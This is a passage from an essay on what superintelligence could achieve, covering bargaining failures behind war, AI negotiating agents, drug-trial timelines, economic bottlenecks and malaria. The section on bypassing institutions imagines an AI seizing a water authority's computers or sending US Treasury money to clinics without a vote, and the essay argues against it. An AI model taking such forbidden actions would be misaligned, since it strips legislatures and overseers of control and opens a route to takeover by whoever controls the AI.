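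Fearon's second reason, which also explains why the water workers strike, is that states sometimes can't commit themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 within five years. A war at that point would be worth 0.8 to A, so A would leave B no more than 0.2 of the territory. Fighting today is worth 0.3 to B. A could promise never to use its new strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise, so B may attack now even though both sides know exactly how strong they are.

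Superintelligence could make this danger worse, because a lead in AI might shift military power faster than any earlier technology did. The coalition Amodei proposes would produce such a shift. His offer to share the benefits would reassure rivals only if they believed the coalition would still share them once it no longer needed to.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that people must work on agreements to share power before the rapid advance begins, while each party still has something the others need. The paper also proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democracies, which would preserve some of that mutual dependence. On this view, leaving the task to a later AI would be a mistake because the strongest party might by then have no reason to sign. Time would also be short. The paper calculates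 that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

Treaties also need ways to verify that the parties comply. AI could sort through satellite images, seismic records and shipping data far faster than human inspectors, and sealed monitors might report whether a factory breaks a limit without revealing anything else about it. But deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. If a state would gain 9 units from cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught, inspectors must catch cheating more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. If the state would lose 9 when caught, a detection rate just over 50 per cent is enough. Verification technology can raise the detection rate, although each side would also use AI to look for new ways to hide violations. The penalty still depends on other states being willing to impose it.

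More radically, rivals could give a jointly built AI control over some of their weapons, with instructions to use them only against whichever side breaks the treaty. That would make the commitment credible if neither side could seize or alter the system. But the machines would have to be on some country's territory, where that country could try to seize them, and a mistake could start the war they were built to prevent. States would also give up the final say over their own defence, which most have refused to give any human institution.

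Fearon's third reason is that the parties may not be able to divide what they are fighting over. Only one of two brothers can be king, for example. He thought this rarely explained a war by itself, because the side that gets the prize can usually pay the other, or the two can take turns. A superintelligence would be good at inventing such arrangements, though a brother who gives up the crown for money still has to trust the new king to pay. A superintelligence would help least with something like the sacred hill, which the two communities refuse to trade for anything else.

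The model treats each state as a single person, which leaves out a common cause of war. A dictator who expects a coup if he makes peace may prefer a war that ruins his country, since other people suffer most of the harm. An AI adviser could show him a treaty that is better for his people, but he would have no reason to sign it.

### Goods that only some people can have

Rank is like the crown, because one person can rise only if another falls. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional" for goods whose value depends on how much a person has compared with others. No amount of wealth or intelligence can put more than a tenth of the population in the top tenth. If every pupil gets an excellent AI tutor, all of them may learn far more, but a university that admits the best 1,000 applicants will still reject everyone else.

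Superintelligence could end hunger and still leave much competition for status. That competition might even intensify, as people who no longer worry about food bid more for the few houses with the best view. States that want to be the most powerful country in their region could also keep competing, because no treaty can give two of them that position.

People can ease competition for rank somewhat by creating new things to compete at. Someone who is unremarkable at work may be the best chess player in her village, and AI could make such communities easier to find. Competitors can also agree to limit what they spend on a contest, as parties do when they accept a cap on campaign spending. This may save everyone money without changing the ranking. But a chess title is a poor substitute for a rank that carries power over other people.

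### Bargaining by AI agents

Most conflicts are over things people can trade, and optimists think AI could settle vast numbers of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination, cooperation, and competent governance", and recommends building AI for making deals now, so that people already use it widely when progress accelerates. Such tools could find treaties that no diplomat had thought of, as well as the moral trades that Forethought has described. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that the greatest gain would come from an intermediary that all parties trust, which would allow deals that nobody now attempts.

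The most detailed proposal is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a personal essay by Seb Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could strike a private deal if there were no transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding one another, negotiating and enforcing the result. Governments often impose blunt rules because these costs are too high.

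Krier imagines that everybody has an AI agent that bargains for them according to their wishes. A mother whose child has asthma wants fewer diesel fumes in her street. Her agent quotes a price to each delivery lorry, and the lorry's agent either pays her and her neighbours or picks another route. If a woman in labour needs the road, the price drops to zero. When a factory wants to emit more smoke, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name one price. Today those residents would probably never organise, and the factory would pay them nothing.

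*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements for the people they represent. In Fukuyama's city, such agents could arrange what no official has time to do: thousands of small payments to shopkeepers for the weeks when their street is closed.

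Easier bargaining doesn't stop people from holding out for more. Krier describes a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each owner would privately enter the lowest sum she would accept, and software would combine these into one offer at a common price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating. But suppose 99 owners would each accept $10,000 and one would accept no less than $500,000. If all must get the same price, the developer has to pay $50 million. If each owner gets only the sum she entered, the total is $1.49 million, but each then has a reason to enter a higher sum. A project worth $5 million to the developer fails under the first rule and may fail under the second.

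Greater intelligence doesn't remove this difficulty as long as people can keep their true price secret. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a large group must agree unanimously, even a worthwhile project will usually fail for this reason. A loyal agent would exaggerate its owner's price whenever that benefited the owner. Krier would discourage this by charging owners a regular fee based on the price they claim, and by making a group that vetoes a project compensate the people who would have benefited. These rules would probably work better than his bidding software, but they weaken the veto. For example, an elderly widow who truly wouldn't leave her home for $500,000 would have to pay to claim a higher price, even though her claim was honest.

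People would also start the bargaining from unequal positions. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash now, and that someone must first decide whether the farmer has that right or the factory has a right to pollute. Krier leaves this decision to existing law and democratic politics, and he suggests public vouchers so that everyone can afford a good agent. Vouchers would narrow the gap between agents, but poor people would still find it harder to turn down a low offer. In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, a reader adds that people with more powerful agents, most likely the rich, might trick the payment system and bribe whoever enforces the rules.

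Enforcement is the most serious objection. Krier says the state must enforce the agents' contracts. He also cites what Acemoglu calls the problem of a "political Coase theorem", which is that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power because nobody above them can enforce the promise. He hopes that public records of every deal would make theft politically riskier and that automated audits would expose corruption. Both would help in a country whose voters and courts can punish a corrupt minister, but where they can't, the minister decides whether to install the audits. No court stands above states, so agreements between them face the problem behind Fearon's second reason for war.

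Finally, people might not accept the results as legitimate. Residents may think a neighbourhood should decide about a factory by giving each person one vote, not by adding up what each household would pay. Krier allows for this by proposing equal votes on questions about a community's values and payments for commercial ones. Somebody would still have to decide which questions are commercial, and the factory's owner and its neighbours would probably disagree about that.

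There is little evidence yet on how well bargaining through AI agents works. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which agents propose dinners to people at a gathering and negotiate community decisions for them. Such a trial can show whether people trust their agents with small matters, but it doesn't test conflicts in which people have armies or could lose their livelihoods.

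### May an aligned system bypass institutions?

Amodei argues that an aligned AI would not override people who block a solution, even if it could, because it would not want to break laws or harm people. He also doesn't think it ethical to force people to accept beneficial technology. He does expect AI to find lawful ways around human obstacles, for example by helping to create new jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

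The difference is whether those who object keep their legal rights. A company that sells household purifiers in Fukuyama's city takes business from the water mafia without overriding anyone. Helping the police arrest armed extortionists doesn't bypass institutions either, because extortionists have no legitimate veto. But an AI would override legal rights if it took control of the water authority's computers and automated the pumps against the workers' will and the council's vote. That would remove a protection as well as an obstacle, because the rules that let a union or a council stop a good project also let them stop a mayor from selling the water company to his cousin.

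The HIV cuts are the hardest case because delay kills people. An AI with access to the US Treasury's payment systems could send the missing money to Zambian clinics in an afternoon, probably saving many thousands of lives. But this would also establish that whoever controls the AI can spend public money without a vote, and the next transfer might pay for a private army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of the period. Letting AI override legislatures for good causes would leave fewer defences against such a takeover.

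Many governments are corrupt, and the people who die when a foreign legislature cuts aid never had a vote in it. This is a strong reason to reform those institutions, and perhaps to give the victims more say in them. But it is only a weak reason to let an AI decide which institutions to ignore, because a dictator's AI could justify overriding them equally well. An aligned system could still do a great deal within the law. It could help Zambia collect more tax and buy drugs more cheaply, show American legislators the effects of the cuts, and plan treatment so that a smaller budget covers more patients. How many people die in the meantime would depend on how quickly governments acted on its advice.

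## Physical limits and the time that experiments take

Even if every government followed an AI's advice, people would still have to wait while builders laid pipes and doctors tested drugs. Some limits on progress come from the laws of physics, which no intelligence can change. But most of the waiting comes from processes that are merely slow, and people have often found ways to speed those up.

### Absolute limits and limits of pace

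No possible technology can overcome an absolute physical limit. For example, removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes at least about 1 kilowatt-hour of energy. Good desalination plants use about 3, so a superintelligence could make them at most about three times as efficient. Vinding says in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that most machines and power plants already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the physical maximum, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of between 2.5 and 7. This is one of his reasons for doubting that AI would lead to runaway growth.

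But inefficient machines are rarely the main reason people lack something. At 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating 50 litres of water a day for one person takes about as much power as a 6-watt light bulb. The Earth receives thousands of times more energy from the sun than humanity uses, so there is enough energy to run many more machines, even if each one is already close to its maximum efficiency.

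Absolute limits matter more when people want to recover something they have lost. Amodei expects AI to prevent Alzheimer's disease but thinks existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. No treatment could restore a memory that existed only in the connections between brain cells that have died, although a treatment might help the patient form new memories.

A limit of pace is how long a process takes with the best available method. For example, the standard treatment for tuberculosis takes six months, but in 2021 researchers reported that a different combination of drugs works in four. No law of physics sets either number. Nearly all social problems involve such delays, such as the time needed to build a water system, train nurses, or test a vaccine. Superintelligence could shorten many of these delays, so the important question is by how much.

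### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking followed by six years of trials. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, development takes 6.4 years. If AI does it instantly, development takes six years, which saves less than five more months. Cutting the trials to two years would also bring development down to six years, even with human researchers thinking at their usual speed.

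Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part used to take. This matters most when the steps must happen in sequence. Suppose a cure requires three attempts, each based on what the previous trial revealed. Even with instant thinking, the cure would take 18 years if each trial lasted six years, or three years if each lasted one. Working on a hundred diseases at once would produce more cures but wouldn't make the first one arrive any sooner.

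### Intelligence saturation

The same kind of bottleneck can limit how much people produce, as well as how quickly. Suppose output Y depends equally on intelligence I and physical inputs K, such as machines, buildings and hospital beds. Economists often write this as

Y = (0.5 Iʳ + 0.5 Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/ε

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. If ε is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

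With K = 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5). This is the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones used to model research, and it never exceeds 2. With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling:

| Intelligence (I) | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

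Two people who agree about how intelligent AI will become can therefore disagree widely about what it will achieve. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that this elasticity explains much of the dispute between AI experts and economists. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people could do the work remotely, and a physical sector, where someone or something has to be on site. Surgery counts as physical even though it requires a lot of thought.

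In the main scenario of *Intelligence saturation*, the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, so adding more AI to a fixed amount of physical production brings smaller and smaller gains, which the paper calls intelligence saturation. Wages rise and then fall as AI pushes workers into physical jobs. In the same paper, Kording compares the limit to batting in baseball, where a player with an infinitely intelligent brain would still miss some balls because his arms can move only so fast.

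Kording and Marinescu expect physical inputs to remain scarce because their prices fall much more slowly than the price of AI. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. They report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a halving about every 13 years. Their source for robot prices dates from 2021, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast.

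Their evidence that intelligence has already begun to saturate is weaker. They note that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the top 3 per cent of earners, and that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. But pay is a poor measure of what people contribute to science, and we may learn little from differences between people about a machine far more capable than any of them.

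Nobody has directly measured the elasticity that matters most. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their figure from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing. The elasticity probably varies between problems and may change over time. A video consultation can replace a trip to the doctor, for instance, but not an operation. Kording and Marinescu accept that new technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the ceiling on what intelligence can do.

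### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links." He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer calculates almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

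*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much weak links matter. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(ε/(1 − ε)). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity (ε) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent.

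All cognitive work accounts for about a third of output, by one estimate. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and to more than three times its present level if it is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, partly because computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent even as computing power grew enormously. This is good evidence that computers have complemented other inputs, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because those computers couldn't take over most of the human tasks that limited their usefulness.

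Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI automates more tasks each year. If automation follows its historical pattern, annual growth rises only to about 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, so that result shows only that the model has no built-in limit on income.

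These forecasts are preliminary and depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry had been automated, and inferred from the answers that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 points.

Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the assumption that automation will come much earlier than Jones expects. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) treats Jones's arguments as strong reasons to expect slow change. If superintelligence arrives with capable robots, few tasks would need a human, and the historical pattern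 would be a poor guide. But Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may still be needed for decades to run a kindergarten or to help someone with dementia who is confused at night.

National income is also a poor measure of progress on social problems, since a cheap cure could save a million lives a year while adding very little to it. But weak links can hold back a single programme too. A vaccination campaign needs vaccines, refrigerators, nurses and willing parents, and a much better vaccine helps little if there are no nurses. Jones adds that the same logic may make AI more dangerous, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

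### What happened when AI wrote more code

Software development offers some of the best evidence on weak links, because it requires few physical inputs and AI is already good at it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code increased the number of changes developers made by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the cumulative increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work on their own raised it to 180 per cent.

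Much less of this work reached users. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 per cent rise in coding led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. On a different measure, Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools produced 741 per cent more lines of code but only 20 per cent more releases. New apps became moderately more common in four large app stores, but people didn't spend more time using apps overall.

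Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the equal-weights formula above, that would cap output at 1.26 times its starting level, however much AI developers used. The result is strong evidence that faster coding alone doesn't produce much more finished software.

But the bottleneck in this study was people, who had to review the code, test it and decide whether to release it. A superintelligence could do all of that, so the study is better evidence about the years when AI can do only part of a job than about a world in which it can do everything. The lack of growth in app use may last longer, because people have only so many hours in a day.

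### Is there a ceiling on intelligence itself?

Some writers argue that extra intelligence would soon stop helping even if physical inputs were plentiful. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns information into useful skill, and that this efficiency has a maximum. In a post quoted by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet compared improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, more polishing changes little. Chollet accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these by using computers.

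Smith thinks Chollet may be right about some kinds of thinking. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when recommending a restaurant. Perhaps nobody could give a much better recommendation, because there is little more to learn from the available information.

The comparison works for tasks with a known best answer. Two people who play noughts and crosses perfectly will always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either. But nobody knows how close the best existing drug or battery is to the best possible one, and the same is true of forecasting. Smith quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but the contests described earlier don't yet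 show whether they are right.

Smith also gives reasons why AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right. One is that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, but companies can add computers and robots by investing more. Another is that AI could learn the small tricks that make some factories much better than others. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says no single person knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge is spread among many employees. With enough cameras and sensors, an AI might help other firms catch up.

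Smith's third reason is more speculative. Language models can write fluently even though linguists never found simple rules that explain how language works. He suggests that parts of physics and economics may also follow patterns that are too complicated for people to understand but that AI could still use. If so, groups of people with computers could not match AI, because they can share only ideas that each of them can grasp.

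### Robots that build robots

Smith's point about building more machines also applies to the ceiling in the production function. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't exceed 2K, so the ceiling doubles whenever physical inputs double. The returns to intelligence level off only if it can't be used to produce more K. One reader of Kording's post objects that poor software may limit robots more than poor hardware does, in which case smarter AI would quickly make them more useful.

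Factories worldwide have between four and five million industrial robots. If robots could build enough new robots to double their number every year, there would be more than four billion after ten years. If doubling took two years, there would be about 150 million. The doubling time therefore matters far more than the number of robots at the start.

How quickly the number of robots can double depends on the slowest essential input. A robot might assemble another in a day, but robots need metal, chips and electricity, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Some of that time goes on permits and lawsuits, which depend on politics. A superintelligence could find ways to recycle metal or use more common materials, but it would still need time to build and test the first factories.

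A large robot workforce would make many problems easier, because it could lay water pipes, build homes and staff warehouses around the clock. It would do much less to shorten processes inside living things, so medicine is a harder test of how fast superintelligence could work.

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Amodei predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He thinks the results could include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan.

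The forecast rests on his claim that AI would increase the rate of major discoveries tenfold. He thinks skill limits that rate now, because the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, sometimes with little money. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

This evidence is suggestive but has other explanations. Successful scientists attract better students and equipment, which helps them succeed again. The 25-year delay before biologists used CRISPR to edit genes came partly from a lack of data. Biologists first recognised in 2005 that CRISPR contained pieces of viral DNA, after researchers had sequenced enough viruses to make the comparison. A superintelligence in 1990 would have had to collect that data first.

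Amodei doesn't expect parallel work to remove every delay, because some experiments have to follow others. He is therefore very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans during those years. But the serial-time calculation suggests that more intelligence would speed up medicine only if it shortened the experiments.

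### Could trials take one year?

Amodei expects trials to get faster because AI will design drugs that work much better. Many current drugs help only slightly, so companies need very large trials to detect the benefit. Suppose half of patients survive a disease with the usual treatment. By the standards described earlier for detecting a policy's effect, a trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group to show that a new drug raises survival to 55 per cent, but only about 17 in each group to show that it raises survival to 90 per cent.

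He points out that regulators authorised mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 after about nine months, and he estimates that a future drug could take about a year. The vaccines were extremely effective, but the pandemic also made them unusually easy to test. In Pfizer's trial, 170 of about 43,000 participants caught COVID-19 within four months, which was enough to show that the vaccine worked. A vaccine for a rarer disease would need more participants or more time.

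In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it unusually well in rats, and about 84 per cent of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for all diseases. Yet these trials usually enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

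This is strong evidence that knowing a drug will probably work doesn't make its trial short, but weaker evidence against Amodei's argument about drugs with very large effects. Suppose 3 per cent of patients on existing treatment break a bone within three years. A three-year trial would need about 14,000 patients to detect a drop to 2.25 per cent, but only about 500 if the drug prevented every fracture. A one-year trial of such a drug would need about 1,550. But Teslo notes that fractures also depend on how often people fall, so no bone drug is likely to work that well.

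Large benefits also don't make side effects easier to find. Researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000. Some harms take years to appear. A few patients who take certain osteoporosis drugs for several years suffer unusual breaks in the thigh bone, which a one-year trial would probably miss.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

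Early trials of drugs discovered with AI show a similar gap between better design and faster testing. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety in small groups. That rate is clearly better than usual. In phase II, which tests for signs that a drug works, four of ten succeeded. That is about average, though ten drugs are too few to rule out a substantial improvement.

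If these rates held and final-stage trials succeeded as often as they do now, about 20 per cent of drugs entering trials would pass all three phases. Teslo puts the current rate at about 10 per cent. The same number of trials could then yield twice as many useful drugs, although each drug would take as long to test as before.

The lung drug rentosertib has taken longer to test than to design. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says that AI helped it find a biological target and choose a molecule in about 18 months. The company had the molecule by early 2021 but published the results of its first trial for effectiveness in June 2025. In that 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and larger trials still have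 to confirm the benefit.

### What could shorten the wait

Suppose the six years of trials in the ten-year programme consist of the four parts below. The numbers are illustrative, but they show which delays a superintelligence and willing regulators might remove.

| Part of the trials | Time now | What could shorten it | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting permission and preparing hospitals | 1 year | Simpler rules, automated paperwork | 2 months |
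| Recruiting patients | 2 years | Stronger drugs that need smaller trials | 4 months |
| Observing patients | 2 years | An early sign that predicts the outcome | 2 years without such a sign |
| Analysing and reviewing results | 1 year | AI analysis, faster regulators | 2 months |

Without an early sign, the trials would still take two years and eight months, most of it spent on observation. If researchers could measure a reliable early sign after six months, the total would fall to 14 months, which is close to Amodei's estimate.

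Even without superintelligence, regulatory reform can shorten the wait before a clinical trial, though not the time a drug takes to work. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. Based on informal interviews, Teslo says that trial sites there can start giving patients drugs in about half the time it takes in the United States.

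Better measurement tools could shorten observation. Doctors already judge HIV drugs by how much virus remains in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to become ill. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as an early sign in osteoporosis trials. She blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process, not a lack of scientific ability. A superintelligence could analyse the data quickly if companies agreed to share it. But checking a new early sign would still require following people for years, as with the nursery programme.

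Simulations could replace many experiments on cells and animals, and perhaps some early trials in people. Their accuracy depends on data from earlier patients, and Teslo argues that current AI systems have too little such data. Small, fast human trials could supply more. These trials would help most with diseases that change within weeks and least with ageing, where the outcomes that matter may take decades to appear.

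Regulators could also approve a drug as soon as patients showed early signs of improvement, then keep following the patients who took it. Patients would get effective drugs years sooner, but some would take drugs that later turned out to be useless or harmful. A superintelligence could estimate those risks, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a shorter wait.

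## Malaria, poverty, factory farming and climate change examined

Solving most social problems means overcoming several obstacles. A new malaria drug has to pass its trials, somebody has to pay for it, and parents have to give it to their children. AI may remove one of these obstacles and leave the others in place. In 2025 the Worldview Investigation Team at Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement, proposed a test for judging how AI would affect a problem as a whole.

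### The Rethink Priorities test

To apply the test, a donor lists the dimensions on which a project must succeed. The team names four: innovation, culture, politics and law, and economics. For each one, the donor judges whether AI would help the project and whether it would also help people working against it. The donor also considers how soon the benefits would arrive, because AI has less time to disrupt a project that delivers them in six months than one that takes fifty years.

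AI alone is less likely to solve a problem if success depends on many dimensions, especially independent ones. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of success on innovation, 90 per cent on economics, and 50 per cent each on culture and politics. If these chances are independent, the project has about a 20 per cent chance of success. An AI that guaranteed success on innovation would raise that only to 22.5 per cent, while a change that guaranteed success on politics would raise it to 40.5 per cent.

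But the dimensions are often connected. A cheaper cure needs less foreign aid, as with HIV treatment, so innovation can make the politics easier. Optimists about AI rely heavily on this connection, and a donor who scores each dimension separately will miss it.

The team is most confident that AI will help with innovation. It also expects economic savings, but is much less sure that AI will bring good cultural or political change. It calls the test tentative and warns that people have often been wrong about what AI can't do. The test also has no weights or pass mark, so two careful donors could apply it to the same problem and disagree.

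### Malaria

The world had an estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, according to *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (World Health Organization [WHO], 2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in the WHO's African region, and most were of children under five.

Malaria control already works well where people can get it. WHO estimates that it prevented a million deaths in 2024. The main tools are bed nets treated with two insecticides, vaccines, and preventive drugs for the rainy season. These drugs reached 54 million children in 2024, up from about 200,000 in 2012. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that 14 million deaths have been averted since 2000, though rising incomes and the growth of cities probably also reduced the disease.

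Burkina Faso had one of the largest recent improvements. Its malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, and cases fell by 32 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* reports that the health minister credited measures including preventive drugs, nearly 15 million new nets and extending vaccination to all 70 health districts. A single year's change can also reflect the weather or the way clinics count cases, and the vaccine reached every district only in August. Still, it is encouraging that malaria fell this much without new science.

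Gains against malaria can disappear quickly. Botswana had nearly eliminated the disease, but cases rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases*. The president said malaria could return rapidly when prevention and surveillance lapsed.

Innovation still matters because mosquitoes and parasites evolve. Mosquitoes in 48 of the 53 countries that report on it resist the insecticide most commonly used on nets, according to The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000*. Parasites partly resistant to artemisinin, the basis of the main treatment, have appeared in several African countries. A superintelligence would be very useful because it could design replacements faster than resistance spreads. The Rethink Priorities team points out that no industry will use AI to help the parasite. Parasites evolve in response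 to every new drug, but they don't evolve faster when AI improves.

AI might best make delivery easier by helping to develop a vaccine that works after one dose. The strongest evidence on the present vaccine, RTS,S, comes from 158 areas of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi that researchers randomly divided into two groups. Among children old enough for three doses, deaths from all causes except injuries were 13 per cent lower in the areas that offered the vaccine. But fewer than 40 per cent of eligible children got the fourth dose, given at around age two, according to Bluewin's *Malaria vaccinations reduced child mortality* (2026).

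In Cameroon, 68 per cent of children got the first dose of the malaria vaccine in 2025, but only 25 per cent got the fourth. Origo's *Áttörést hozott a malária elleni vakcina, mégis sok gyermek marad védelem nélkül* (2026) attributes the drop to travel costs, a lack of reminders, weak follow-up and families' other duties. If one dose were enough, the same clinics and staff could fully protect 68 per cent of children, but the other 32 per cent would still get no vaccine.

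No such vaccine is ready. In November 2026, UW Medicine's *Malaria vaccine shows 87% efficacy in clinical trial* (2026) reported promising results for PfSPZ-LARC2, a candidate containing live, weakened parasites. Researchers exposed volunteers to malaria 12 to 16 weeks after the last dose. Two of the 15 vaccinated people became infected, as did all seven who received a placebo, according to UA.News' *US malaria vaccine shows 87% efficacy in phase 1 trial*. With so few people, the true efficacy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent, and nobody knows how long the protection lasts.

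The trial design in Veeva's *first in human pfspz larc2 vaccination chmi* also included three doses, each injected into a vein, which would be hard to do for millions of infants. One of the vaccine's inventors said in Seattle Children's *New Vaccine Candidate Holds Promise to Conquer Malaria* that reaching this candidate had taken nearly 20 years. AI could probably shorten that search a great deal, though the trials would still take time.

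Gene drives would need even less delivery. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Suppose 1 per cent of the gene copies in a mosquito population carry a perfect drive that does its carriers no harm. If mosquitoes mate at random, the share without the drive is squared in each generation, so it falls from 99 per cent to about 8 per cent (0.99²⁵⁶) after eight generations, which take less than a year in a warm climate. The share with the drive rises to about 92 per cent, whereas an ordinary gene would stay at about 1 per cent.

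A gene drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry the malaria parasite, the aim of the Tanzanian project described in allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). It could also wipe mosquitoes out by making them infertile, though a drive that harms its carriers spreads more slowly and gives resistant mosquitoes an advantage. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria, a research project, hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*.

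Target Malaria's experience in Burkina Faso suggests that politics may take longer than the science. By its own account, the project released genetically modified mosquitoes there in August 2025, after 13 years of work in the country. The mosquitoes did not even carry a gene drive, and two national agencies, an ethics committee and the local villages had agreed to the release. A week after the release, the authorities told the team to stop, and within days the government ended all the project's work in the country.

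*Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News) reports that a coalition of local campaigners had strongly criticised the release. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) also describes a disinformation campaign. So malaria control has organised opponents, but they oppose particular tools and don't want the disease to continue. AI could help these opponents spread false claims as easily as it could help scientists answer those claims.

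Some of the opposition to releasing modified mosquitoes is reasonable. A representative of the campaigners fears unpredictable effects on the environment, and African experts want their own countries to own the data and decide who is liable if something goes wrong. A superintelligence could estimate the ecological risks much better, but if one country approves a release and its neighbour refuses, the mosquitoes may cross the border anyway.

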